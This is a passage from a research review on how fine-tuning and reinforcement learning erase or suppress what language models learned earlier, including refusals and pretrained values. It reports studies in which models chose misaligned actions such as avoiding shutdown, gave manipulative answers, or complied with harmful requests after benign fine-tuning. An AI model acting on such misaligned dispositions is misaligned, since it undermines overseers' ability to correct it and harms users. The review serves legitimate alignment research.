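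The researchers then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts and removed the single strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. Removing one direction per matrix seems too small a change to put thousands of separate facts back, so the fine-tuned model had probably kept them. Higher learning rates also made the temporary collapse deeper in a smaller model, which suggests some of the extra forgetting at high rates is suppression.

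*Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) restored abilities by removing nearly the opposite part of the update. It kept the update's strongest directions and discarded the many weak ones that resemble random noise. Across 14 fine-tuned models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, this repaired about 81% of the damage on average, and the models kept 97% of their performance on the new task. The repair also restores a large part of the original weights, so it can't show what the fine-tuned model still contained. The two results would be compatible if a few strong directions cause suppression and accumulated noise causes erasure, but the studies measured different abilities in different models.

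The same caution applies to *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which brought fine-tuned models back to 93.4% of their base models' average general score by attaching a small extra network whose design was learned from labeled general examples. The extra network had about 0.13% as many parameters as the model, so it probably didn't supply much knowledge of its own.

Replay may need fewer old examples to protect representations than to protect outputs. In *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025), a small store of old examples was enough to keep old categories distinguishable inside a network, but keeping outputs correct required a much larger one. This might be why 1% replay removed only about half of the forgetting when Ibrahim and colleagues continued training on German, though they measured only outputs.

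### Why one token ratio can't describe both losses

The bilingual model lost French in at least two stages. It stopped producing French at a training ratio below 0.001, and it had largely lost the ability to process French by 0.01. The ratio at which a pretrained tendency disappears therefore depends on which loss we mean.

Both points also move with the learning rate, by different amounts. The bilingual model's representations began to deteriorate after about 100 steps at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵. If the grammar's 1/η² rule held for this model, the deterioration would begin after 10,000 steps at 6 × 10⁻⁶ (a ratio of 0.1) and after a million steps at 6 × 10⁻⁷ (a ratio of 10). The ratio for suppression would grow only tenfold with each tenfold cut in the learning rate. This extrapolates well beyond the threefold changes in rate that the researchers tested, and weight decay would probably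 shorten the longer times.

Batch size matters for a similar reason, since both formulas count steps. If each update moves the parameters about as far regardless of batch size, training on the same tokens in batches eight times larger leaves an eighth as many steps for either kind of forgetting. Luo, Lee and colleagues did not vary the batch size.

They did not vary the length of pretraining separately either. Representations lasted longer in models pretrained ten times as long, but those models were also trained on two versions of the grammar with more rules and had larger parameters. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether more pretraining protects representations.

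Luo, Lee and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. Noise should accumulate in any long training run with Adam, but the steady push may differ in reinforcement learning because the model trains on its own responses. Those responses still contain whatever habits the reward doesn't discourage, whereas English-only text contains no French.

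## Refusals and pretrained values after further training

Counting flipped answers works only for questions with a right answer, so it can't show whether a model's tendencies last longer than its factual knowledge. Several groups have instead trained a tendency into a model at a known stage, trained the model further and checked how often the tendency still appeared. Some studied refusals of harmful requests, and others studied values, meaning which of several actions a model prefers in a dilemma. Refusals weakened after very little later training, while values taught in pretraining mostly persisted. But the researchers measured refusals and values in different ways, which may explain part of the gap.

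### Documents about well-behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. One version also received 5.5 billion tokens, about 1% of the total, of synthetic documents in which an AI system faces a tempting choice, such as whether to avoid shutdown, and behaves well. Another received as many documents about AI systems that behave badly. The baseline, which they call unfiltered, received neither.

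The test has 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned action, and the misalignment rate is how often the model picks the misaligned one. Tice and colleagues wrote their documents around 2,671 of these questions and held back the rest. Before any fine-tuning, the version with good examples had a misalignment rate of 9% on the questions used for the documents, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. On the held-back questions the rates were 6% and 40%, so the improvement extended beyond the scenarios used for the documents.

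All versions then went through the same later training. Fine-tuning took about 4 billion tokens, and roughly 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers added at most another 1.1 billion:

4 billion / 550 billion ≈ 0.007

With the pairs included, the ratio is at most 0.009. Afterwards, when the prompt asked the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9% with the good examples and 34% for the unfiltered model. Under the plainer prompt "You are an AI assistant", which is closer to the one used before fine-tuning, the rates were 12% and 41%.

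Tice and colleagues also added the documents late, in mid-training or in a final billion tokens of continued pretraining. The share lost, L, can be calculated for each version if the unfiltered model after the same later training serves as F. For the version with good examples throughout pretraining, L is (9.2 − 12.4) / (9.2 − 41.0) = 0.10.

| Synthetic documents | When added | Tokens | Misaligned before | Misaligned after | Share lost |
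|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 44.7% | 41.0% | – |
| Good behavior | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 12.4% | 0.10 |
| Good behavior | Mid-training | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 20.2% | 0.41 |
| Good behavior | Final billion | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 14.4% | 0.34 |
| Bad behavior | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.8% | above 1 |
| Bad behavior | Mid-training | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 46.8% | 0.78 |
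| Bad behavior | Final billion | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 47.5% | 0.80 |

The same later training removed about a third of a late-taught good disposition and four fifths of a late-taught bad one, probably because the fine-tuning data included safety examples, which reinforced good behavior and counteracted bad behavior. The model trained on text about bad behavior throughout pretraining even ended up better behaved than the model pretrained on unfiltered data. Tice and colleagues suggest that earlier exposure to bad behavior may make a model easier to train away from it.

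The effect of good examples seems to last longer when they appear throughout pretraining, but those models also saw eleven times as many of them, so the effects of timing and amount can't be separated. The shares are also rough, because the prompts used before and after further training differ slightly and the researchers trained each version only once.

Another experiment continued ordinary fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions, a ratio of 0.0013. Misalignment rates stayed near their starting values at every checkpoint, although the theory that models revert toward their pretraining predicts some change. However, each update used about a million tokens, so the run made only about 700 updates. The multiple-choice questions also came from the models' own mid-training, so part of the run repeated earlier training data.

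Harmful data had a much larger effect. After Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all versions gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects, regardless of how they were pretrained.

The most relevant result for humanlike character is in the study's appendix. Before fine-tuning, the versions differed in how often they chose manipulative or callous answers on a personality questionnaire, but they barely differed on the five standard personality traits, such as extraversion. The later training removed most of the differences in manipulative and callous answers, although the same models kept their choices in AI dilemmas.

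### Values and refusals in the same models

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* measures both refusals and pretrained values in the same models. The main models have 3 billion parameters and were pretrained on 500 billion tokens. The researchers added a short first-person comment that judges the text by a written list of 35 principles to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. These comments make up 0.55% of the tokens. One version was trained on them throughout pretraining, one only at the end, and one in both periods. Two comparison models were trained without them. The models were then fine-tuned on 300,000 conversations totaling 145 million tokens, for a training ratio of 0.0003.

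The comments affected values more when they were included from the start. Models trained with them throughout followed the principles more closely and made fewer risky choices in dilemmas that the training had not targeted. Comments added only at the end did not improve these choices, but they protected refusals at least as well.

When the researchers fine-tuned some models on the original answers to the same prompts, instead of answers written in the voice of the comments, the extra advantage on the dilemmas disappeared. So the choice of 145 million tokens of fine-tuning data determined whether a disposition taught this early, across 500 billion tokens, was visible. The models may still have held the values, which would make this suppression rather than forgetting, but the experiment doesn't test that.

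The researchers then trained the finished models on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. At the models' maximum sequence length of 2,048 tokens, this is at most

60,000 × 2,048 ≈ 123 million tokens

or 0.00025 of pretraining. If the samples were as long as the average fine-tuning conversation, about 480 tokens, the ratio would be 0.00006.

Every model's values weakened, but the models that had seen the comments from the start stayed ahead. Refusals weakened much more. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complied with, rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the version. The researchers counted an attack as successful if any of five answers was harmful, so the rate for a single answer would be lower. Seeing the comments early did not clearly protect refusals.

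Adding 3,000 safety examples from the earlier fine-tuning, one for every 20 chemistry samples, kept the attack success rate at about 2% and largely preserved the values too. The researchers describe this as recovery. But the examples were mixed into the chemistry training, so the result shows that replay prevents the loss, not that refusals persist in the model after it stops refusing. The earlier experiment in which ten refusals restored Llama 2's behavior is better evidence for that.

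These models learned to refuse mostly in fine-tuning, as Llama 2 did, so the chemistry training should be compared with that earlier fine-tuning, not with pretraining. The chemistry training used 0.2 times as many examples as the earlier fine-tuning and up to 0.85 times as many tokens.

### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

Refusals weaken after even smaller amounts of harmless training. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two released assistants with three passes over 3,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions with answers. If the examples averaged 1,000 tokens each, this training would total 9 million tokens, or one for every 2 million in Qwen2.5's pretraining.

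| Examples chosen from Dolly | Attack success, Qwen2.5 7B | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| At random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| With the largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| With middling gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The three selections had the same number of examples and the same learning rate. The selection with the largest gradients raised attack success by 16.3 points in Qwen2.5 and 11.9 in Llama 3.1, while the one with mid-sized gradients raised it by 3.7 and 1.7. Bach and colleagues found that the examples with the largest gradients were mostly short-answer tasks, where the expected reply is much shorter than an assistant's usual style. A formula that counts only tokens would predict the same loss of refusals for all three selections.

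How the model first learned to refuse also matters. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety data, including example refusals, at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60% or never. After the usual instruction tuning, they fine-tuned the models for one pass through GSM8K, probably no more than 4 million tokens.

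How early in pretraining the safety data was introduced affected how well the models resisted harmful requests afterwards, but the earliest start was not always the best. According to the study's summary, starting after 20% to 60% of pretraining worked best, but in its results for the models fine-tuned on math, starting at 0% or 20% did. A later start also means less safety data in total, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of the amount of data.

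### Are values really more durable?

One explanation is that values taught early become part of how a model represents many subjects, while refusals taught late form a thin layer on top. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* favors this explanation, noting that two other disturbances, neither involving further training, also broke refusals but left the early-taught models ahead on values.

The other explanation is that the values tests measure stated answers, not conduct. Researchers measure refusals by judging the replies a model writes, but both studies measure values by offering a few fixed options. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the models picked the first option shown about 95% of the time, whatever it contained, so the researchers could not use their plain answers. Instead, they showed each question about the principles with its options in four different orders, added up the log-probabilities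 the model gave each option, and took the option with the highest total as its choice. A model can favor the good option by this measure and still act differently.

The chemistry training made the measurement harder still. The early-comment model's total probability on the four answer letters fell from 0.60 to 0.14 because it had begun to answer in prose. Under the usual scoring, it chose the option consistent with the principles 40% of the time, where chance is 25%. When the researchers began its answer with words such as "The best course of action is option", the score rose to between 55% and 57%. About 15 points of the apparent loss of values therefore came from the change in answer format. The scores from before the chemistry training used the original prompt, so the size of the remaining decline is uncertain. The comparison between models is more reliable because all of them answered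 the new prompt.

In a test of free writing, the researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular principle, then gave the models prompts that called for it. The model with early comments still cited the missing principles at 21% of its normal rate, while the model without comments never did. This is some evidence that pretraining can shape what a model writes even without later examples of it, though about four fifths of the behavior here depended on fine-tuning.

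A third explanation is the content of the later training, which would fit the steady push that Luo, Lee and colleagues found in their grammar experiments. In ordinary fine-tuning data, the assistant nearly always does what the user asks, so each example may push the model toward compliance. Chemistry lessons and Python exercises have little to do with the choices in an AI dilemma, so the values may have lasted because nothing in the new data opposed them. The table from Tice and colleagues supports this explanation, since the same safety data affected good and bad dispositions so differently, but nobody has tested it directly on refusals.

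Early exposure to data during pretraining also protects knowledge and behavior other than values. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* tests this with musical text and instruction following. Models with 135 million parameters received 10 billion tokens of pretraining, then a stage of training on music or instructions, then 200 million tokens of other data, a ratio of 0.02 to pretraining. Mixing some of the second-stage data into pretraining reduced later forgetting of both music and instruction following. In the music experiments, models with and without early exposure had nearly the same loss right after the second stage, and the benefit appeared only with further training.

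When the total amount of music was fixed, models that saw more of it in pretraining were worse at music immediately after the second stage but better after the third. Values taught early may therefore last more because of when the model learned them than because they are values. None of these studies followed facts and dispositions in the same models through the same run, so they can't show how quickly one is forgotten relative to the other.

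### The doses tested so far

| Experiment | Earlier tokens | Later tokens | Training ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, first later training | 550 billion | 4 to 5.1 billion | 0.007 to 0.009 | Good values mostly kept |
| Tice and colleagues, further fine-tuning | 550 billion | 0.73 billion | 0.0013 | No clear change |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, chemistry | 500 billion | at most 0.12 billion | at most 0.00025 | Values weaker, refusals much weaker |
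| Sam and colleagues, math | 600 billion | about 4 million at most | under 0.00001 | Refusals depend on when safety data began |
| Bach and colleagues, Dolly, Qwen2.5 | 18 trillion | about 9 million at most | under 0.000001 | Attack success up sixfold with random examples |

The token counts in the last three rows are upper estimates. The rows with the smallest ratios show clear losses and those with the largest show good retention, nearly the reverse of what we would expect if a higher ratio caused more forgetting. But the rows differ in model, data and type of disposition, so they don't show how forgetting scales with the ratio.

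No study found so far varies the amount of later training widely enough to show how forgetting of values or refusals scales with it. Tice and colleagues come closest because they checked their models at several points during further fine-tuning, but that run covers ratios only up to 0.0013. None of the experiments in the table used reinforcement learning as the later training, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* lists the effect of reinforcement learning on its installed persona as an open problem.

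## Elasticity: a theory in which dataset sizes set what is lost

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, derived forgetting from a theory instead of fitting a formula to experiments. Theirs is the only account covered here whose theory includes a ratio of data volumes. They argue that a model retains what it learned from each dataset according to the dataset's size, so further training weakens what it learned from a small, late dataset, such as examples of safe answers, far more than what it learned from the huge pretraining corpus. They call this tendency to return to pretrained behavior elasticity. A later version (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025), with the added subtitle *Evidence From Data Compression*, won a Best Paper award at the ACL conference in Vienna.

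### A model as a compressor

Predicting text and compressing it are nearly the same task. A good compressor gives short codes to common sequences and long codes to rare ones. If a model assigns probability p to a sequence, the ideal code under that model has length −log p, which is also the model's loss on the sequence. A model that predicts a dataset better can therefore compress it further.

Ji and colleagues represent a dataset as a tree of zeros and ones. Each path from the root to an endpoint is one response, and its probability is the response's share of the dataset. A model with a finite number of parameters can hold only the top d layers of the tree, so it cuts longer responses into segments of length d.

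When there are several datasets, the model compresses all of them with a single tree. With |D| for the size of a dataset, the probability of a response is then

p = (|D₁| × p₁ + |D₂| × p₂ + |D₃| × p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

where D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ the alignment data, D₃ the new data, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the response's shares in each. A dataset's influence depends only on its size, and the order of training plays no role.

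### The theorem and its proof

The theorem uses two ratios:

k = |D₁| / |D₂| and l = |D₃| / |D₂|

It compares γ₁ and γ₂, which measure how well the model compresses the pretraining data and the alignment data relative to a code that treats all responses as equally likely. When k is very large and l is very small,

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl)

The derivatives give the change in compression per unit of new data, and Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". Ji and colleagues conclude that both datasets lose compression as new data arrive, but the pretraining data lose about k times less.

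The proof assumes that the three datasets are independent of each other and that their response probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. The distribution has the same parameters for all three datasets, and Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the theory's main limitation. They write each dataset's code length as an average over the combined tree, differentiate it with respect to l, and let k grow without limit while l shrinks to zero. If the average mass is set to 1, the results are

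pretraining data: 1 / (k(k + 1))

alignment data: (k + α²) / (k(k + 1)(α² − 1))

where α controls how unequal the probabilities are. The first shrinks as 1/k² and the second as 1/k, which gives the factor of k. With k = 1,000 and α = 3, they are 0.000001 and 0.000126, so the alignment data change 126 times as much.

The factor of k holds up when checked, but the signs are wrong. Before the new data arrive, the code is already the best one for the two old datasets combined. To a first approximation, a tiny change to the best code leaves the total encoded length of those datasets the same, so if one takes more bits to encode, the other must take fewer. The pretraining set is k times larger, so its change per response is k times smaller and in the opposite direction. The proof gets the signs wrong because it simplifies the pretraining term by dropping a quantity about as large as the final result.

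The new data determine whether the pretraining data or the alignment data are compressed less well after further training. If the new data resemble pretraining text more than alignment data, the alignment data are compressed less well, as the theory of elasticity requires. If all three datasets are unrelated, as the proof assumes, the pretraining data are compressed slightly less well and the alignment data are compressed better, because training on unrelated text evens out a code that was tuned almost entirely to pretraining.

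### An example with a thousandfold difference

Suppose a model can either comply with a certain kind of request or refuse it. Refusals make up 10% of responses in the pretraining set and 90% in the alignment set, which is a thousandth the size. The new data contain only compliant responses and are a tenth the size of the alignment set.

| Data in the combined tree | Calculation | Chance of refusal |
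|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100 / 1,000 | 10.0000% |
| Pretraining and alignment | 100.9 / 1,001 | 10.0799% |
| All three | 100.9 / 1,001.1 | 10.0789% |

The new data increase the code length of an average alignment response by 0.000089 nats and reduce that of an average pretraining response by 0.000000088 nats, about a thousandth as much.

The example also shows a problem with the theory. Alignment raised the chance of refusal by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the new data had almost nothing to undo. Real fine-tuning can make refusals nearly certain with a far smaller share of the data, because gradient training gives more weight to recent data, as Thede and colleagues showed. The effective k could be smaller for requests that seldom appear in pretraining text, but the theorem uses the sizes of whole datasets.

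### Going back compared with going forward

Ji and colleagues first tested whether undoing fine-tuning is easier than continuing it. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on data for following instructions, answering truthfully or answering safely, and saved a checkpoint after each quarter of the data. They then trained a later checkpoint on answers generated by an earlier one, and the earlier checkpoint on answers generated by the later one, with the same prompts and settings. They measured the cross-entropy between each resulting model and the checkpoint it was trained to imitate, with lower values meaning a closer match.

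These are the results for the first and third checkpoints, with the backward direction given first:

| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.167 / 0.235 | 0.184 / 0.235 | 0.234 / 0.259 |
| Truthfulness | 0.201 / 0.254 | 0.183 / 0.243 | 0.239 / 0.290 |
| Safety | 0.285 / 0.288 | 0.246 / 0.261 | 0.228 / 0.271 |

Training back toward an earlier checkpoint gave a lower cross-entropy than training forward in all 27 comparisons, including those between neighboring checkpoints. The median gap was only about 8%, and in the closest case the two values were 0.1719 and 0.1721. Cross-entropy also includes the uncertainty of the model being imitated, so part of a gap may come from differences between the targets. The earliest checkpoint had already been through a quarter of the fine-tuning, so the experiment shows that models return more easily to an earlier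 stage of fine-tuning, but it didn't test a return to their pretrained state.

### Rebound

In a second set of experiments, Ji and colleagues tested the return to pretrained behavior more directly. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. In one task, the model continued the openings of IMDb film reviews, and a classifier measured the share of positive continuations. In the other, it responded in safety-related conversations, and a second model scored how safe the responses were.

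In Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, a small number of negative examples brought the score down to the pretrained model's level. Beyond that level it fell much more slowly. Three further comparisons followed:

- **Model size:** Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rebounded too.
- **Amount of pretraining:** Checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, showed the same pattern as pretraining grew from 2 to 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. A separate comparison at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 trillion agreed.
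- **Direction:** Models trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second also rebounded, so the effect isn't specific to undoing good behavior.

Ji and colleagues also replaced the second stage with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They marked the negative reviews as preferred, and the models rebounded, with the rebound varying with model size and pretraining volume in the same way as before. DPO here used ready-made reviews rather than the model's own outputs, so this result doesn't settle what on-policy reinforcement learning would do.

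The rebound results appear as curves, without tables of values, so it is hard to say how much elasticity grows with a given increase in model size or pretraining. The theorem has no term for model size, so it doesn't predict the effect of size. The evidence for the effect of pretraining volume comes from checkpoints of one run. Qi and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, such checkpoints can behave differently from models pretrained separately.

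None of these experiments measured how well the models still compressed their pretraining data, so the factor of k remains untested. The theorem also requires the new data to be much smaller than the alignment data, but in the experiments l ranged from 0.01 (100 negative examples after 10,000 positive) to 2 (2,000 after 1,000).

Bach and colleagues looked for elasticity in their fine-tuning runs on everyday instructions. They measured the KL divergence between each fine-tuned model and both the pretrained and the aligned model:

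| Examples selected | Qwen2.5 7B, to pretrained | Qwen2.5 7B, to aligned | Llama 3.1 8B, to pretrained | Llama 3.1 8B, to aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Middling gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Training on examples with large gradients left the models closer to their pretrained versions, which fits a pull toward pretraining. But the selected sets of examples were equal in size, so dataset size can't explain why the pull varied. Bach and colleagues also checked whether large gradients point from the aligned parameters back toward the pretrained ones. They found only a modest tendency in the last layer and none in the middle layers, and call this support preliminary.

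### A rebound that leaves traces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the rebound without reference to dataset sizes. They follow S, the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. In the simplest case, where the answer is one token and training on a token directly affects only that token's score, one update changes S by

learning rate × S × (1 − S) × (driving force + rebound force)

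The driving force comes from the training data. The rebound force comes from the model's own current outputs:

rebound force = −S × N₊ + (1 − S) × N₋

N₊ measures how narrow the model's range of aligned answers is, and N₋ does the same for the other answers. Each is the sum of the squared probabilities within its group, so it is 1 if the group has only one answer and 0.1 if it has ten equally likely ones. If S is 0.9 and N₋ is 0.1, a model with a single stock refusal has a rebound force of −0.89, and one with ten equally likely refusals has a rebound force of −0.08.

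Huang and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on four sets of refusals, ranging from one fixed sentence to answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on less varied refusals had lower safety scores and lost safety faster in later training, even on ordinary instructions. All four sets had the same number and type of prompts, so these differences came from the variety of the answers, not the size of the dataset.

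The formula may also explain some of the flattening in Ji and colleagues' curves. The factor S × (1 − S) is 0.25 when S is 0.5 and 0.09 when S is 0.1, so the score changes more slowly as it approaches zero, even without a pull toward pretraining.

The main challenge to elasticity comes from a test of what remains after a full rebound. Huang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on a behavior for 128 to 1,024 steps, then on the opposite behavior until its score returned to the starting level. They then measured its loss on the data from the first stage. These are averages over three runs, in nats per token:

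| First-stage data | Never trained on it | 128 steps | 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 2.990 | 2.882 | 2.875 | 2.869 | 2.863 |
| Negative reviews | 3.037 | 2.919 | 2.914 | 2.909 | 2.902 |
| Safe answers | 1.380 | 1.148 | 1.106 | 1.072 | 1.044 |
| Harmful advice | 2.326 | 2.164 | 2.188 | 2.100 | 2.143 |

The loss never returned to its original value, and it was lower the longer the first stage had lasted, except for harmful advice. When the researchers repeated the first stage's training, models with a longer first stage relearned the behavior faster. Two models with the same score can therefore differ in how easily an old behavior comes back, which suggests that later training suppresses the behavior rather than erasing it.

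Huang and colleagues call these results "compatible with the elasticity account" but argue that a pull toward pretraining alone doesn't explain them. Elasticity doesn't predict complete forgetting, because the alignment data stay in the combined tree, but the trace they would leave is tiny. In the thousandfold example, the alignment data lower the loss on an average alignment response by 0.007 nats, while the safe-answer loss here fell by up to 0.336 nats per token. The predicted trace would be even smaller in practice, because pretraining data outweigh fine-tuning data by much more than a thousand to one.

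The first column of the table is a weak baseline, though, because the models in the other columns had also trained on the opposite behavior. Negative reviews can teach a model to predict reviews in general, which may explain part of the drop between the first two columns. Testing a model that went through only the second stage would show how much. Huang and colleagues also limit their theory to fine-tuning on little data and say that its validity at industrial scale is unclear.

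### When later data rival pretraining

The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it requires the new data to be much smaller than even the alignment set. The idea of a combined tree can still be extended to it. Suppose a tendency appears in a share B₀ of the pretraining responses and in none of the later ones. Ignoring the small alignment set, at a training ratio r the model would show it with probability

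B(r) = B₀ / (1 + r)

The share lost is then r / (1 + r), which is 0.5 when the amounts of earlier and later training are equal (r = 1) and 0.91 when r = 10. That half-loss point would be the same whatever the model's size or learning rate, and no other account covered here produces a stable one. It would be close to the turning point that some people expect for humanlike character. The loss would be gradual, with no threshold.

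Sequential training doesn't behave this way. The bilingual model of Luo, Lee and colleagues stopped writing French at a ratio below 0.001, where the combined tree predicts a loss under 0.1%. In the other direction, the values that Tice and colleagues taught during pretraining mostly survived later training on other material.

Replay also reduces forgetting much more than the tree model can explain. In the 10-billion-parameter runs of Ibrahim and colleagues, 5% replay prevented most of the forgetting, even though it raised the old corpus's share of all training tokens only from 50% to 52.5%.

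The tree also limits how much worse predictions of pretraining text can become. At ratio r, every pretraining response keeps at least 1 / (1 + r) of its former probability, so its loss rises by at most ln(1 + r), or 0.69 nats at a ratio of 1. That limit applies to the total over a segment of text. The loss of Ibrahim and colleagues' larger model rose by 0.23 nats per token, which adds up to more than the limit for any segment longer than three tokens.

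## Reinforcement learning on a 3B model: divergence as the predictor

Most of the experiments covered so far trained models on text that someone else wrote, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of one model on the same tasks by fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, and forgetting followed the KL divergence between the original model and the trained one. This relationship has no term for tokens, steps or pretraining, so it doesn't give a ratio of later training to pretraining.

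### The same tasks by two methods

Shenfeld and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an assistant with 3 billion parameters, on math problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. The fine-tuned copies learned from example answers. DeepSeek R1 wrote the math answers and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers, and the researchers kept only those with the correct final result.

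The other copies were trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, here 64, and software scores each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, and the update raises or lowers the response's probability in proportion to that advantage. If 16 of the 64 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right response has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 64 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. The researchers added no KL penalty.

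The researchers measured forgetting on six benchmarks of commonsense, truthfulness, academic knowledge, instruction following and coding. A method can forget less because it learned less of the new task, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best combinations of new-task accuracy and retention that each method achieved.

With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as the new task improved. Fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only by losing older abilities. The loss was steepest in math, where old scores dropped sharply even for small gains on the new task. In chemistry and tool use, the loss became severe as accuracy on the new task neared its peak. A 7-billion-parameter robot model showed the same pattern when it learned to pick up a can and was then tested on opening and closing drawers.

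A lower learning rate can't fully explain reinforcement learning's advantage. Reinforcement learning used rates from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, which are within the range used for fine-tuning and 20 to 100 times the rate used in OLMo 2's reinforcement learning. Fine-tuned models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters lost similar amounts of old ability for the same gain in chemistry skill, although larger models forgot less in most of the earlier experiments.

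### A forgetting law based on divergence

To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. They trained it to classify images of handwritten digits and of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any answer with the same parity as the digit counted as correct, so the network could label a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Many different behaviors were therefore perfectly accurate, as in most language tasks.

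With about 500 results per method, counting checkpoints, they tested how well different measures of change predicted forgetting on the clothing images:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original‖trained | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, trained‖original | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Parameter change, weighted by sensitivity of the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (squared distance) | 0.55 |
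| Total absolute parameter change | 0.34 |

The researchers measured output changes only on the new task, so applying the law doesn't require the old data. Results from reinforcement learning and fine-tuning fell on the same curve. A curve of the same kind fit the language models less well (R² of 0.71), which the researchers attribute to noisy estimates of divergence and accuracy.

The sensitivity-weighted parameter change resembles Watts and colleagues' formula, which combines distance moved with curvature, but it predicted forgetting much less well than divergence did.

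If divergence determines forgetting, then fine-tuning on the nearest correct answers should also cause little forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with what they call an oracle. For example, if any even digit is a correct answer when the network is shown a 4, the original network might give each even digit a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02. The nearest fully correct distribution drops the odd digits and raises each even digit to 0.20, at a divergence (trained‖original) of 0.11 nats. A network that always answers 0 is also fully correct, but its divergence is 1.71 nats.

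Fine-tuning on answers drawn from the nearest correct distribution caused less forgetting than any other method, including reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's results. So in this small network, the target distribution mattered more than the algorithm.

### Why a model's own answers keep it close

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the small divergence to on-policy training. With a right-or-wrong reward, their argument has four steps:

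1. The model writes responses to a prompt. They are mostly responses to which it already gives a fair probability.
2. The reward picks out the right ones. On average, the update equals a fine-tuning step on the model's own right responses, scaled by the share that are right. Subtracting the group's average only reduces noise.
3. Those responses, in their existing proportions, form the distribution of right answers that lies closest to the current model.
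4. The updated model writes new responses, and the process repeats. The target therefore moves with the model, whereas in fine-tuning it stays wherever the example answers are.

The third step follows from a short identity. Let p be the model and q any distribution that contains only right responses. Then

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p among right responses) − ln(chance that p is right)

The last term is the same for every q. The first term is zero only if q keeps the correct responses in the same proportions as the model does, so that q is the closest to the model. Under ideal conditions, repeating the process leads to the correct policy closest to the starting model.

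In this idealized account, a humanlike tendency survives if it doesn't affect the reward, and shrinks more the more it lowers the reward. Suppose again that a model expresses frustration in 20% of its replies to a hard task. If frustrated replies and the others are each right half the time, keeping only the right replies leaves frustration at 20%. If frustrated replies are right only a quarter of the time, and the others still half the time, their share falls to 0.05 / 0.45, or 11%.

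Unlike fine-tuning, reinforcement learning uses both on-policy data and wrong answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two features separately on the chemistry task. On-policy training that used only right answers behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, which learns from right and wrong answers written by other models, behaved like fine-tuning. On-policy data therefore explains the advantage better than wrong answers do.

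### Where the argument can fail

By the identity, a model that is right half the time needs a divergence of at least 0.69 nats to become always right. The minimum is 4.6 nats at a 1% success rate and 13.8 nats at one in a million. In theory, reinforcement learning finds the solution with the smallest divergence, but that divergence may still be large. A long run on progressively harder tasks could reach a large divergence even if each update is small.

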